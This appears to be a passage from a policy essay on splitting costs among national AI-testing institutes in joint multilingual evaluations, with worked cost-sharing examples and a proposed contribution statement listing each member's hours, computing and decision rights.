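Each institute would pay 70 to run a one-language test alone. An equal split saves each of them 45, which seems fair if all four benefit equally. But D would have to spend a quarter of its budget, and may leave as a result. If each institute pays for its own language, the smaller ones save 60 each and the lead saves nothing. The lead might still accept because it gets results in three more languages and keeps control of the platform. Under a split by capacity, every institute pays the same percentage of its budget.

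The splits also affect what members ask for. If D wants to add a second language at a cost of 10, it pays 2.50 under the equal split and 1 under the capacity split, so it may ask for a language that isn't worth the full cost. If D has to pay the full 10, it may reject a language that would be worth 6 to D and 6 to the others.

How costs are shared also affects the lead's incentive to control its spending. If the lead overspends on the platform by 20, the others pay 15 of that under the equal split, 10 under the capacity split and nothing if the lead covers the platform. Members that share a lead's costs therefore need to see its accounts, as companies do under the EU's rules on chemical data.

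Under a capacity split, members also have a reason to understate their budgets. If B reported a budget of 150 instead of 250, its bill would fall from 25 to 16.70 and the lead's would rise from 50 to 55.60. National income is harder to misreport than a testing budget, but it may bear little relation to what an institute can spend.

One way to measure the lead's control is to calculate how much more the others would have to pay if it left. They would need 90 to run their three languages. Under the equal split, each of their bills would rise from 25 to 30. If the lead had been paying for the platform and the others now shared that cost equally, each bill would triple from 10 to 30. Under the capacity split, their bills would rise by 80%. When the lead pays more, the others lose more if it leaves, so it is harder for them to refuse its choice of subject.

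As a compromise, each institute could pay for its own language, and all four could share the remaining 60 in proportion to their capacity. The lead would pay 40, B 25, C 19 and D 16. No institute could add a language at the others' expense, and the lead would no longer be the only one paying for the platform. D would pay more than under the capacity split, but it could contribute annotation hours instead of money if the members agreed on a price for them beforehand.

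### Publishing who did what

None of these arrangements works well if members can't see what the others contributed. A contribution statement, published with the results, would list each member's role, hours, computing and decision rights. For the imaginary test above, it might look like this:

| Institute | Role | Staff hours | Computing | Decision rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Built the platform, ran the main test | 900 | 3 billion tokens | Chose the judge, drafted the scoring rules |
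| B | Wrote 40 tasks, annotated one language | 400 | None | Set the pass mark for its tasks, voted on the other rules |
| C | Annotated one language and reran it | 250 | 0.2 billion tokens | Voted on the scoring rules |
| D | Translated and annotated one language | 200 | None | Commented on the scoring rules, no vote |

Each institute would fill in its own row during the test, and another member that had worked with it would confirm the entry. Tokens are a better unit than money because a discount would make the same work look smaller. The statement could describe roles using the categories that Adan and colleagues used to code the joint tests, such as leading the design or contributing new parts. If each of the agent test's 70 contributors spent an hour on the statement, the total would be 70 hours, or less than two weeks of full-time work for one person.

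From such a statement about the network's tests, readers would have learned whether Japan was a lead in the multilingual test, who chose the settings that the EU AI Office varied, and what the American "input" consisted of.

Hours are the easiest entry to inflate. If an institute spends 47 hours annotating 1,398 answers but reports 94 hours, that works out to about four minutes per answer, which is believable. Listing outputs beside hours therefore exposes only gross exaggeration. It also keeps efficient institutes from appearing to have done less work than slow ones.

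Asking a partner to confirm an institute's reported hours helps only if the partner has a reason to object. Two institutes that both want to impress their ministries could approve each other's inflated hours. A coordinator could check a few timesheets at random, though some members may refuse to show theirs to a foreign government.

Decision rights are easy to exaggerate too, because a lead can give every member a vote on the scoring rules and then circulate the draft the day before the deadline. The statement should therefore also list the main decisions, who proposed each one, who objected and whether anything changed. Members might settle disagreements privately to keep them off the list, but even a short list would show more about their influence than a column of formal rights.

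Publishing the hours each institute worked could also reduce contributions. In laboratory experiments, many players gave less when they learned that others were giving little, and a finance ministry might do the same if the table showed its institute doing half the work. A small institute's 200 hours may also look trivial beside the lead's 900, even if they took up most of its staff's time. Adding each institute's total staff to the table would let readers judge its hours against its size.
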